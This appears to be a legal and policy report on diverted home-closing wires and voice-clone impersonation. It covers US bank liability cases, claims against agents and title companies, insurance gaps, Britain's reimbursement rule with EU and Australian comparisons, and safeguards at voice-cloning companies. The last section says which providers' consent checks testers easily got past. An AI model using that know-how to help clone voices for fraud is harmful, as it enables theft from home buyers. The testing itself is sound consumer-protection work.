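The fund has one possible defence against its own bank. If the name and account number on a wire conflict and the person paid had no right to the money, a customer that isn't a bank doesn't have to pay for the wire unless its bank proves the customer had notice that payments might be made by number alone. The same rule could protect the home buyer. But one signed statement is enough to prove notice for all later payments, so she should check her account agreement for one before she sues. If the false email gave the mule's real name as the "escrow agent", the name and number don't conflict and she can't use this rule.

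She can also sue the account holder. In the comments' example, Roe has to return the money if he took part in the fraud, but may keep it if he honestly sold the thief gems and took the wire as payment. A money mule who has passed everything on may have nothing left to return.

### Studco v. 1st Advantage: warnings nobody read

In October 2018 Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, received an email in the name of its steel supplier, Olympic, announcing a change of bank. Studco redirected four payments totalling $558,868.71 to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, a longtime customer who thought she worked as an assistant to real estate professionals. The payments went through ACH, an automated system for transfers between banks, but Article 4A applied to them as it would to a wire.

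According to the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (Niemeyer and Wynn, 2025), the credit union's software compared the names and recorded a warning for each payment. The software produced hundreds to thousands of warnings a day, some only because an initial was missing, and nobody routinely read them.

After a trial, the district judge awarded Studco the full amount, reasoning that proper routines would have revealed the mismatch. The Fourth Circuit reversed because Section 207 requires actual knowledge, and it isn't enough that a careful bank would have found the mismatch. The court added that checking every trivial difference would halt the payment system.

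The strongest evidence against the credit union concerned the last two payments. On October 25, Taylor's attempts to wire money overseas set off a sanctions alert, and a compliance manager opened an investigation. The credit union then accepted more than $150,000 in two more deposits. Judge Wynn thought a court could infer that someone had seen the earlier warnings by then. He still voted against Studco, because he believed it could claim a refund only from its own bank, JPMorgan Chase.

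The decision gives banks an incentive to leave their mismatch warnings unread, because reading them may give a bank the knowledge that makes it liable. Katten's *The More You Know Can Hurt You* makes this point in its title. The court worried about delay, though European banks already compare names within seconds. That worry is reasonable when software flags a missing "Jr.", but weaker when a six-figure payment meant for a company goes to an individual's account.

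The court amended its opinion on April 2, 2025. The March version says the criminals hacked Studco's email, while Quimbee's later case summary, *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, says they hacked Olympic's. The difference didn't affect the credit union's liability, but it could have mattered a great deal if Studco and Olympic had sued each other.

### Approved Mortgage v. Truist: the money after it arrives

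The Seventh Circuit's 2024 decision in *Approved Mortgage Corporation v. Truist Bank*, reproduced on FindLaw, gives victims a better chance of recovering their losses. In the summer of 2021, hackers allegedly got into the systems of Approved Mortgage, a lender, and changed the wire instructions for two mortgage payoffs. The lender passed the instructions to a title company, MVP, which wired $217,108.33 and $333,536.65 through its bank, BankUnited, to an account at Truist.

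The instructions named Truist itself as the beneficiary, but the account belonged to a company called AER Operations. According to the complaint, Truist had stopped a suspicious wire to the same account less than two weeks before the first payment. It still let the company's representative withdraw $546,658 in cashier's checks on August 9, five days after the second payment. Other people then turned the money into cryptocurrency. Approved Mortgage paid off the two old loans with its own funds, and MVP transferred its legal claims to the lender.

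The court dismissed the claims under section 207. If a bank knowingly accepts a payment whose beneficiary name and account number conflict, the victim's remedy is a refund under section 402, and only the bank that took the victim's payment order owes it. Under this "privity" requirement, MVP's refund had to come from BankUnited, which it had paid, and BankUnited could then claim from Truist. Approved Mortgage objected that the rule makes victims sue an innocent bank and spares the careless one. The court replied that the drafters had deliberately chosen to unwind a failed transfer one payment order at a time.

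The lender kept part of its negligence claim. Article 4A covers how a bank accepts a transfer and credits an account, so state negligence law can't add duties at that stage. But the court held that Article 4A doesn't cover what happens afterwards, and that the lender could pursue its claim about the cashier's checks.

This distinction fits closing fraud because mules have to withdraw or forward the money. A buyer who can show that the beneficiary's bank ignored clear warnings before a withdrawal has a claim that section 207 doesn't block, at least in the Seventh Circuit. She must also show that the bank owed her a duty of care, and courts are often reluctant to find that a bank owes one to people who aren't its customers. The Seventh Circuit left that question to the trial court and, because the case was at an early stage, assumed that the lender's allegations were true.

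In *Lee T. Corrigan, LLC v. JP Morgan Chase Bank, NA* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, a building contractor alleged that Chase knew its account holder wasn't the intended recipient. That allegation is essential under section 207, but people outside the bank rarely know what its employees saw until the lawsuit gives them access to the bank's records.

### The agent, the lawyer and the title company

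If people involved in the closing helped the thief, for example by forwarding the false instructions or failing to warn clients about a hacked mailbox, the buyer can make three kinds of claim against them.

To prove negligence, she has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and that her loss resulted from a breach of that duty. Many states have an "economic loss" rule, which can block negligence claims for purely financial harm, especially when a contract covers the relationship. To prove breach of contract, she has to show that the defendant broke a promise, such as a commitment to send wire instructions only through a secure portal.

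A fiduciary claim relies on the stricter duty of someone who handles another person's affairs. A title company that holds escrow money must follow the parties' instructions, and if it sends a seller's proceeds to an impostor, it may still have to pay the seller. It has a better defence against a buyer whose wire never reached it, because it can argue that it never held the stolen money. The buyer would then have to show that the company's duties to her began earlier, perhaps when it took her deposit.

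The best-known verdict for a buyer is *Bain v. Platinum Realty*, from a federal court in Kansas. In 2018 a jury held a real estate agent and her brokerage responsible for 85% of a $196,622 loss, or about $167,000, and the judge refused to overturn the verdict. The main dispute was whether the agent herself had emailed the false wire instructions to the buyer. The case shows that an agent can be liable even though a criminal stole the money. But other courts don't have to follow a jury's verdict, and an agent who never handled the instructions would have a much stronger defense.

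The Sixth Circuit set out a more general test in *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a dispute between two car dealers. One had sold the other 20 Ford Explorers for about $736,000. A hacker who had broken into the email account of the seller's manager sent false wire instructions, and the buyer paid the hacker. The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again. The Sixth Circuit reversed and called for a trial on which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud. If both dealers' carelessness had contributed to the fraud, the trial court was to divide the loss according to their fault.

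The seller might have secured its email better, and the buyer might have phoned before sending so much money to a new account. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), a federal judge in Florida put the whole loss on a buyer who had received conflicting instructions and hadn't called to find out which were right. Dorsht argues in *Deposit Contracts Do Heavy Lifting As Fraud Moves Upstream* (August 2026) that courts increasingly consider parties "upstream" best placed to notice warning signs.

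A home buyer may fare better under the test than a car dealer, because she has far less experience with large payments than the title company. If nobody warned her or gave her a trusted phone number, the professionals were arguably better placed to prevent the loss.

### Dividing a $300,000 loss

Suppose the agent forwarded the false instructions without checking them, the title company knew that someone had hacked its mailbox but didn't tell its clients, and the buyer didn't call to verify the instructions. Who bears the loss depends on the percentages of fault the jury assigns and on state law.

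| Jury's division of fault | Rule in the state | Buyer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 30%, agent 40%, title company 30% | Each side's fault reduces its claim | $210,000 |
| The same | Any fault by the buyer defeats her claim | $0 |
| Buyer 60%, agent 25%, title company 15% | Each side's fault reduces its claim | $120,000 |
| The same | More than 50% fault defeats her claim | $0 |
| Thief 50%, buyer 15%, agent 20%, title company 15% | Each defendant pays only its own share | $105,000 |

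Most states reduce negligence damages by the claimant's share of fault and bar recovery entirely once that share reaches about half. A few, including Virginia and Maryland, generally bar recovery if the claimant was at all at fault. The credit union in *Studco* raised the Virginia defence, but the Fourth Circuit didn't need to decide it.

The last row shows why defendants like to blame the thief. Some states let a jury assign fault to a criminal who isn't in court, and the buyer is then unlikely to collect that share. Other states don't let careless defendants reduce their responsibility by pointing to a deliberate crime they should have guarded against.

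Any money the banks freeze and return reduces the loss. The buyer normally pays her own lawyers, and the fees can exceed what she recovers, as they did for Tom Cronkright after the Sun Title fraud.

### Does a good clone excuse the victim?

No American court appears to have decided whether a cloned voice makes a victim's trust more reasonable or strengthens the duty to check. The question doesn't matter in a claim under section 207, because the section's comments make the payer's carelessness irrelevant. It matters in a claim against the closing parties, where a court may reduce the buyer's award for carelessness or ask whether she was justified in believing a false statement.

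The buyer can argue that she relied on a familiar voice to confirm the payment, as people always have, and that a jury shouldn't expect her to notice a difference most people can't hear. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners usually accepted a cloned voice as the same person.

The defendants can use the same experiment against her. If people can't recognise a clone, a voice on an incoming call is poor evidence, and a careful person has to check another way. Since 2024 the FBI has advised people to hang up and call back, although a warning counts for less if it never reached the buyer.

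A formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, helps to compare these arguments. Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a ten-minute call costs the buyer $7 of her time, it is worth making to protect $300,000 whenever the chance of preventing a theft is above roughly one in 43,000. The FBI's 2022 count of property-related victims works out at about one for every 1,750 home sales. The call is worth making by a wide margin, even if it would prevent only some of the thefts.

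A convincing voice clone should excuse the buyer for believing the caller, but only partly for failing to call back. That failure is easier to excuse if her agent had told her to expect a confirming call, or if nobody had given her a number to use. A title company has a much weaker excuse, because its staff should know that an incoming call is little proof of who is calling.

The closest older case, *Apache Corp. v. Great American Insurance* (2016), involved an ordinary human voice. A caller posing as a supplier asked the oil company Apache to change the supplier's bank details. Apache asked for a formal letter, received one by email and phoned the number printed on it. It then sent about $7 million to the thieves' account and recovered only some of it. When Apache claimed on its insurance, the Fifth Circuit attributed the payments partly to Apache's failure to investigate the new details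 properly. The dispute was about an insurance contract rather than negligence, but the court plainly gave little weight to a call to a number the thieves had supplied.

### What insurance covers

Apache also lost because its policy covered "computer fraud", and the court considered the email incidental to a payment the company had authorised. Insurers now often sell separate cover for this kind of deception, under names such as "social engineering fraud", but it tends to have a low limit.

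| Protection | What it typically covers | Likely gap after a diverted closing wire |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber policy | Hacking, investigation costs and sometimes stolen funds | Low limit when an employee sends the money willingly |
| Crime policy | Theft by employees and computer fraud | May exclude payments that the firm authorised |
| Professional liability policy | Claims that the firm did its work carelessly | May exclude theft or misuse of clients' funds |
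| Closing protection letter | A title agent's theft, or failure to follow written closing instructions | Money that never reached the agent |

Policy limits can leave a firm with most of the loss. In *Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. AXIS Insurance* (2021), a manufacturer lost more than $1 million to false payment instructions. The Fifth Circuit held that only the policy's $100,000 coverage for social engineering applied, because employees had knowingly made the payments. By contrast, the Sixth Circuit held in *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018) that a computer-fraud policy covered payments to someone posing as a supplier. Coverage for a large loss can therefore depend on minor differences in policy wording.

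A title company's deception coverage may also not extend to fraud by someone impersonating a party the company pays. Star Title, a Florida firm, sent a mortgage payoff to a thief posing as the lender. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the insurer's refusal to pay because the policy covered only losses to impostors posing as an employee, customer, client or vendor, and the lender was none of these. A firm buying such a policy should ask for wording that includes lenders, sellers and the other parties to a closing.

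Some policies pay only if the firm verified the instructions first, often with a call-back. This encourages good practice, but a proper call-back would have stopped most of the thefts the firm wants to insure against. These policies therefore mainly cover cases where the check failed, for example because a thief had hijacked the lender's phone line. If the policy requires a call to a number obtained in advance, calling the number in the false email won't meet that requirement, and neither will receiving a call from a cloned voice. The firm also needs a record of the call, since the insurer will ask for proof.

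A closing protection letter is a title insurer's promise to cover losses from certain misconduct by the agent who handles the closing. Lenders commonly get one, and buyers can in some states. If a title agent receives the lender's money and pays it to the wrong account against written instructions, the letter may cover the loss. It is unlikely to help a buyer who sent $300,000 straight to a money mule, because the title agent never had the money.

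The buyer usually has no insurance that covers the loss. Her owner's title insurance doesn't cover theft of the purchase price, and homeowners' policies rarely cover a large payment the owner made willingly. Insurance matters to her mainly because it determines whether a small estate agency or title company can pay a judgment.

### Proposals to make banks pay

The most direct federal proposal has been the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which Democrats in Congress introduced in 2024. It would have extended the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments a consumer makes because of fraud, and divided the cost between the sending and receiving banks. This would have given the invented buyer the claim she now lacks. Congress didn't pass it before the session ended. The TRAPS Act, a Senate bill from 2025, is much more modest and would set up a task force on payment scams.

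State officials are also trying to change banks' responsibilities through the courts. In July 2026 a New York judge allowed the attorney general to continue a separate suit against the operator of Zelle, a payment app owned by large banks (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*). The attorney general accuses the operator of enabling more than $1 billion in scams. A win could pressure banks to prevent more fraud, but Zelle payments aren't wires and the case won't change Article 4A.

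Supporters of shifting losses to banks argue that banks can spread the cost over millions of customers, while one theft can ruin a household. The beneficiary's bank also controls the mule's account. In *Approved Mortgage*, only Truist could have refused to issue the cashier's checks. If banks had to pay when they ignored warning signs, they would have a reason to act on them.

Banks reply that wires are useful because they are fast and final. Title companies rely on this when they pay out a buyer's money within hours. If banks had to refund deceived customers, they might delay large payments, refuse more of them or raise fees, and a buyer can lose the house because of a delay. Banks would also have to identify false claims by people working with the supposed thief. These objections are stronger for closings than for small transfers, since a single refund could be $300,000. ABA Banking Journal's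 *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion* (2025) describes the brief that the industry's trade groups filed in support of Citibank, which opposes even New York's narrower theory.

A narrower change to section 207 would answer some of these objections. Legislators could require the beneficiary's bank to hold a large payment briefly if the account has not received such sums before and the name plainly doesn't match. The bank would be liable only if it released the money without asking the sender's bank. This rule would not affect most wires or make banks insure every mistake. It would also remove the advantage a bank gains under *Studco* by leaving its warnings unread. It would not help a buyer who copied the mule's real name from the false email. Only a broader duty to reimburse victims, like the one Britain introduced in 2024, could cover her loss.

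## The British reimbursement rule and its European and Australian counterparts

Since October 7, 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of "authorised push payment" (APP) fraud, in which someone is tricked into sending money to a thief. A defrauded home buyer can therefore often get much of her money back, but banks only have to reimburse up to £85,000 per claim, and a diverted house payment can easily exceed that. Under Article 4A, an American buyer in the same position would normally get nothing from either bank.

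### Who qualifies and what the banks owe

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) gives the rule's terms, and Frontier Economics describes the same main terms in its July 2026 evaluation for the regulator. The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses. The sending and receiving accounts must both be in the UK, though the victim can live elsewhere. The payment must go through Faster Payments, which carries most everyday transfers, or CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments. The rule doesn't cover international transfers, payments for illegal purposes, disputes with a genuine seller or transfers to an account the victim controls.

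A claim works like this:

1. The victim reports the fraud promptly, and no later than 13 months after the last payment.
2. Her bank notifies the receiving bank within two hours and asks it for evidence, but decides the claim alone.
3. Her bank has five business days to repay her. It can pause the clock while it waits for information, but must close the claim by the 35th business day.
4. She gets back up to £85,000. The bank may keep an excess of up to £100.
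5. The receiving bank then pays her bank half of the required sum.

A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer if it proves that the customer took part in the fraud or acted with gross negligence, which the regulator describes as a "significant degree of carelessness". Customers must take account of specific warnings from their bank or the authorities, report promptly, answer reasonable questions and agree to involve the police, but they have no explicit duty to call back to verify a payment request.

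A buyer who trusted a cloned voice has a good claim unless she ignored a clear warning that this particular payment was probably a scam. A notice that the payee's name didn't match may not be clear enough by itself. If the bank considers her vulnerable to the scam because of her personal circumstances, it can't reject her claim because she was careless or deduct the excess, but the £85,000 limit still applies.

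### CHAPS and the £85,000 limit

Parliament's 2023 law required a reimbursement rule only for Faster Payments. The Bank of England, which runs CHAPS, decided that consumers should get comparable treatment on both systems, so it wrote closely matching rules. Both sets of rules took effect on the same day, partly to stop fraud from moving to CHAPS, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2024).

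The Payment Systems Regulator first chose a limit of £415,000, the same as the upper limit at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks. According to its *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024), the regulator reconsidered amid concerns about payment firms' solvency, investor confidence and competition. It settled on £85,000, and the Bank of England's *CHAPS reimbursement rules explanatory notes* (2024) set the same maximum for CHAPS.

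The limit affects few victims, since more than 99% of reimbursable Faster Payments claims fall below it. It matters more for CHAPS, which many buyers use for house payments. Frontier Economics cites industry figures for 2025 of fewer than 200 CHAPS scams totalling £17.6 million, an average of at least £88,000, compared with a little under £1,000 for Faster Payments scams.

### A £120,000 deposit

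In a hypothetical case, a buyer in England is about to close on a house. An email in the name of her solicitor, the lawyer handling the purchase, gives her the details of a bank account that a thief controls. A caller who sounds like the solicitor confirms the details, and she sends £120,000 by CHAPS. The account is at another British bank, and the thief empties it before she discovers the fraud.

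| What happens | Buyer's bank pays | Receiving bank pays | Buyer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank repays up to the limit and charges the excess | £42,450 | £42,450 | £35,100 |
| Bank repays up to the limit without an excess | £42,550 | £42,450 | £35,000 |
| Bank chooses to repay everything | £77,550 | £42,450 | £0 |
| Bank proves gross negligence | £0 | £0 | £120,000 |
| The limit is £415,000, as first planned | £59,950 | £59,950 | £100 |

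These sums assume that the £100 comes off the capped amount. A bank that waives the excess bears the whole £100, because the receiving bank's half is calculated as if the buyer had paid it. A bank that repays more than £85,000 also bears the extra alone. Even so, banks that had signed an earlier voluntary code repaid an average of 37% of the value above the limit. Splitting the payment in two wouldn't help the buyer, since the limit applies to the whole claim.

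If she discovers the theft two days before the closing, the £85,000 reimbursement may come too late to save the purchase, and she still has to find another £35,000. She might recover the £35,000 from the solicitor if the firm's carelessness helped the thief.

The rule gives less protection when the solicitor sends the money. The Payment Systems Regulator says a lawyer's payment may qualify if the client personally authorised it. But if someone posing as the seller tricks the solicitor's staff into sending the sale proceeds to the wrong account, the firm itself ordered the payment, and it has no claim if it is too large to count as a very small business.

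### How much victims get back

Banks returned £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money in claims they accepted as reimbursable, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82% of claims within five business days and refused 3% because the customer hadn't taken enough care. These figures cover only Faster Payments, so they provide very little information about large house payments.

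The 88% also leaves out many people who asked for their money back. Nearly a third of the roughly 438,300 claims didn't qualify, some because the customer was in a dispute with a seller. Frontier Economics compared repayments with all confirmed scam losses and found that the share repaid rose from 54% before the rule to 65% after it. The regulator's figure for claims within the rule's scope is 97%, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026).

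A victim's chances of repayment also depend on the bank. On the broader measure, individual firms repaid between 21% and 94% of losses. Some of that gap comes from differences in record-keeping and in the kinds of scam customers face, but firms also judge carelessness differently. One refused more than a quarter of claims on that ground, while others refused none.

### Did the rule reduce fraud?

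Frontier Economics estimates that scam losses over Faster Payments were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700.

By contrast, UK Finance's figures show that authorised fraud losses rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Frontier Economics dates each scam by when it happened, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so some claims closed in 2026 probably concern payments from before the rule. This difference in dating will explain less as those older cases run out. Frontier Economics' data also stop in September 2025, so fraud may have risen since then.

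It is also hard to credit the rule with all of the earlier fall, because it applied to every bank at once, leaving no comparison group. The best evidence for its effect is that fraud fell most where the rule created the most pressure. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. One firm said the rule had prompted a review led by its chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment" in new controls.

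But unusually high rates often fall towards the average anyway. Payee-name checks also expanded in October 2024, beyond the large banks that already had them, so they may have contributed to the improvement at smaller firms. The rule probably reduced fraud, but the £73 million doesn't measure its effect.

Some thieves may have switched to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on those transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics puts banks' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the entire increase in international fraud, and also prevented £18 million of scams that victims haven't yet reported, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. The estimated benefit could also be too low, since fraud might have grown without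 the rule.

### Charging whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply

The economic case for making banks pay comes from an idea about accidents that the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. If the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply has to bear it, that party has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the loss. It may save money by doing nothing if someone else bears the loss.

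Suppose a bank receives 1,000 unusually large payments into new accounts, and one of them is a stolen £60,000. Questioning all 1,000 account holders would cost £20 each, or £20,000 in total, and would stop the theft. That is less than the £60,000 loss, but a bank that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to spend it. If the bank must cover half the loss, it would be spending £20,000 to avoid losing £30,000.

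The regulator made this kind of argument for charging receiving banks, which "provide the accounts that fraudsters control and use". Before the rule, these banks generally paid nothing towards reimbursement.

An equal split can also discourage banks from making worthwhile checks. If each check cost £40, it would still be worth spending £40,000 on checks to prevent a £60,000 theft, but a bank liable for only £30,000 wouldn't do it. The £85,000 limit further weakens the incentive to prevent large thefts. The split makes sense mainly because each bank has information the other lacks. The buyer's bank knows that she has never sent so much money before, and the receiving bank knows that the account is new or belongs to someone who isn't a solicitor.

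The easiest precaution in a home purchase may be a call-back, which depends on the buyer and her solicitor rather than either bank. This is a good argument for leaving some of the loss with them. But a buyer who doesn't know about the risk can't respond to the incentive, while banks see this fraud repeatedly and can build one check for millions of customers. The British rule doesn't require the solicitor to pay anything, even when the thief got everything he needed from a hacked mailbox at the firm.

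### Careless customers, blocked payments and small banks

Critics worried that people would stop being careful if they expected a refund. There is little sign of this so far. Banks refused only 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the fraud. But banks told Frontier Economics that gross negligence is hard to prove, so low refusal rates don't necessarily mean that customers are being careful. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so most had no reason to change their behaviour, though awareness may grow. A £100 excess would hardly influence someone sending £120,000, but the £35,000 above the reimbursement limit gives them a strong reason to call before paying.

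Another objection is that banks will delay or block honest payments. Frontier Economics found more checks and interruptions, mostly for riskier payments such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad, but use of Faster Payments kept growing. Neither Frontier Economics's findings nor the regulator's public data include a count of delayed payments. The regulator had predicted that friction and delay would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. A cautious bank would question a large payment to a new account, but buyers can reduce the risk of a delay or block by telling the bank in advance.

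Small firms have a more concrete complaint, because a single house payment can cost a receiving bank £42,450, which matters much more to a start-up than to a large bank. For most firms, reimbursement costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one they rose by 2.6%. However, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Our APP scams performance data reports* (2026) lists 11 smaller firms among the 20 highest receivers of fraud, so charging them puts pressure on the firms whose accounts thieves use most. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market, though a year is too short to judge its effect on competition.

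Banks also object that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. Two thirds of authorised payment scams start on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). In 2024 figures cited by Frontier Economics, scams that began with a phone call or text accounted for 12% of cases but 31% of the money lost, while those that began on online platforms accounted for 69% of cases and 30% of the money. The average call or text scam therefore cost about six times as much as the average online one. Phone companies pay nothing under the British rule, even when they let a thief display a false number.

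### The European and Australian alternatives

The EU and Australia involve phone companies and online platforms more directly, but neither promises a general refund like Britain's.

| | Britain | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| When banks pay | Most authorised payment fraud, up to £85,000 | When a thief poses as the customer's bank, or the bank lacked proper fraud controls | When the bank broke its duties |
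| Who else has duties | Nobody under this rule | Online platforms and telecoms firms | Telecoms firms and certain online platforms |
| Position in late 2026 | In force since October 2024 | Agreed in November 2025, but not yet binding on firms | Law since February 2025, with duties starting industry by industry |

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would make a bank refund a customer tricked into paying by a thief posing as the bank, provided she reports the fraud to the police and the bank. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it could have to compensate the bank. Telecoms firms would have to cooperate with banks to fight fraud. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in November 2025, but the transition period after formal adoption lasts more than a year.

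The EU's refund for bank impersonation would not cover a buyer deceived by someone posing as a solicitor. To get her money back, she would have to show that her bank had failed in another duty, such as maintaining proper fraud controls. The buyer in the British example would therefore get a refund much more easily under the EU rules if the fraudster had cloned her bank manager's voice.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires firms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with large fines for those that don't. A victim can seek compensation from a bank, phone company or platform that broke its duties, and several firms may share the cost. The victim could potentially claim against the phone company that carried a call from a fake solicitor, but would need evidence of what each firm did wrong, and the firms hold most of that evidence. The duties apply to an industry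 only once the government has designated it, so a buyer defrauded in 2026 would first have to check whether they had begun for the firm she wants to pursue.

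## Safeguards at companies that provide voice models

The British, European and Australian rules place duties on banks, phone companies or online platforms, but none is aimed at the company whose software produced the voice. That company can turn a customer away, ask for proof that the speaker consented to the cloning, refuse certain voices and scripts, mark the audio, and help the police trace it.

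For property closings, the most useful safeguard is a proper check that the speaker has consented to having their voice cloned. Several large providers now require consent, and a thief who has only a loan officer's promotional videos can't easily supply it. But the thief can instead use an invented voice or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its maker's control.

### Consumer Reports' test of six products

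In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products, which Brookman (2025) described to a Senate committee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. The researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each product, using publicly available recordings. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, they also read the companies' privacy policies and sent the companies questions, which some didn't answer.

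| Product | Proof of consent | Customer details | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box | Contact details and payment | $5 |
| Lovo | Ticked box | Name, email or both | Free |
| PlayHT | Ticked box | Name, email or both | Free |
| Speechify | Ticked box | Name, email or both | Free |
| Resemble AI | Phrase recorded live | Contact details and payment | $1 |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Name, email or both | Free |

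Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* says four of the products failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reports that five had safeguards that were easy to bypass, adding Resemble AI, whose live-recording requirement the researchers easily got past. Only Descript's check was somewhat effective.

Consumer Reports picked the six products to represent a range of practices, so the four-out-of-six result isn't an estimate for the whole market. The test also doesn't show how often criminals use these products. But the news outlet Proof News, which is unrelated to the identity-check company Proof, examined eight platforms in 2024 and reached much the same conclusion about consent.

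### What has changed since the test

ElevenLabs already had safeguards beyond a ticked box. Biometric Update reports that the company pointed to customer screening, a voice-verification test and a block on hundreds of public figures' voices. According to its current safety page, *Safety*, the company requires technical verification for "Professional Voice Cloning", its higher-quality product. The page includes no such commitment for the quicker, cheaper clones.

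By July 2026, Speechify had added a step that looks like a consent check, showing customers a script for the speaker to read. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, tested this step with law students from UCLA. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that the software didn't verify the reading, so the only real requirement was to tick the box. A false safeguard can be worse than none if it persuades customers, or the people whose voices they copy, that somebody is checking.

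No regulator or court has ruled on this advocacy group's complaint. But it is more recent than the Consumer Reports test, and the group checked the product itself instead of relying on its terms of service.

Meta bought PlayHT's developer in 2025. Lovo and Speechify didn't immediately respond when Axios asked about their safeguards in April 2026.

### Knowing the customer

A company that knows who its customers are can ban them and, if necessary, identify them to the police. Consumer Reports recommends collecting a credit card number as a minimum. The card is more useful for recording who the customer is than for deterring fraud through the cost of a subscription. Speechify's cheapest plan with cloning is $19 a month, and the Consumer Federation found that customers must pay for a year in advance. The total of $228 is trivial to someone trying to steal an $82,000 closing payment.

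A card number doesn't prove identity, because a thief can pay with a stolen card, but it gives investigators a transaction to follow. An email address gives them much less, because anyone can create one in a minute under any name.

Companies could use stronger checks, such as matching a customer's face to a passport. But many people use synthetic speech because they have dyslexia or have lost their own voice, and requiring a passport to have a document read aloud would be excessive. The check is easier to justify for someone who wants to clone a particular person's voice.

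### Proof that the speaker agreed

In a recorded consent check, the service shows a statement and the speaker reads it aloud. The recording is weak evidence of consent unless the software also confirms that the words match the statement, that the voice matches the sample to be copied, and that a living person is speaking.

OpenAI asks for two recordings, one of the speaker reading a set consent phrase and another for the model to copy. Microsoft's consent statement includes the speaker's name and the name of the company that will use the voice, so consent recorded for one company doesn't match another company's application.

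| Provider | Who can clone a voice | Proof of consent |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Customers vetted at sign-up | Technical verification for professional clones |
| OpenAI | Eligible customers | Set phrase read by the speaker |
| Microsoft | Approved customers | Statement naming the speaker and company |
| Google (2025 policy) | Approved customers | Recorded consent statement |
| Resemble AI (2025 test) | Anyone who paid | Phrase recorded live |

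NBC Miami reports that a consent statement like Descript's is difficult to falsify except with a clone from another service. One careless provider can therefore weaken the consent checks at other companies. Requiring a randomly chosen sentence within a short time limit would make the fake harder to prepare, though live cloning makes this less effective.

Before adopting its present policy, OpenAI offered no voice cloning to the general public. In early 2024, its Voice Engine model could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. OpenAI decided to "preview but not widely release" the model because of possible misuse, according to Speech Technology Magazine's *OpenAI Holds Off on Voice Cloning Tech for Now*. In June, OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explained the technology and left open whether the company would ever release it widely.

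The restraint kept one capable model away from criminals for a while, but other companies were selling voice cloning, some with only a ticked box as a safeguard. OpenAI now sells custom voices with the consent check described above. Unless the whole market holds back, a company can probably reduce misuse more by selling cloning carefully and showing rivals how to do the same than by withholding it.

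### Blocked voices

To block a voice, a provider lists it and runs speaker verification on each new sample. If the sample is too similar to a listed voice, the software does not create the clone.

A list of voices that customers may not clone is suited to presidents and film stars, but nobody would put an escrow officer in Grand Rapids on one. A list long enough to include people like her would also block many honest customers. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, and that its errors are independent. It would turn away about 0.5% of honest customers if the list held 500 voices, and 63% if it held 100,000 loan officers, lawyers and title agents.

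Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, argue that attackers have an incentive to choose people whose voices are useful but who have weaker legal and platform protection. Estate agents fit that description because they publish hours of their own speech to attract clients, and few have a lawyer watching for copies.

### Scripts and patterns of use

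Providers can also scan the text that customers ask a voice to speak. Consumer Reports recommends blocking phrases common in scams. In a Consumer Federation test, Speechify's voices spoke every script based on a known fraud, including scripts about an unpaid delivery fee, a boss who needed gift cards and a grandchild in jail.

A filter should catch those, but it would have much more trouble with fraud in a property closing, because the false message can be almost identical to a real one. A title company might use a synthetic voice to remind buyers that their funds are due on Thursday, and a thief could say nearly the same thing. The crucial false detail, the account number, may be in an email that the voice company never sees. With live voice conversion, there is no typed script to scan, so the provider would have to transcribe the speech as it arrived.

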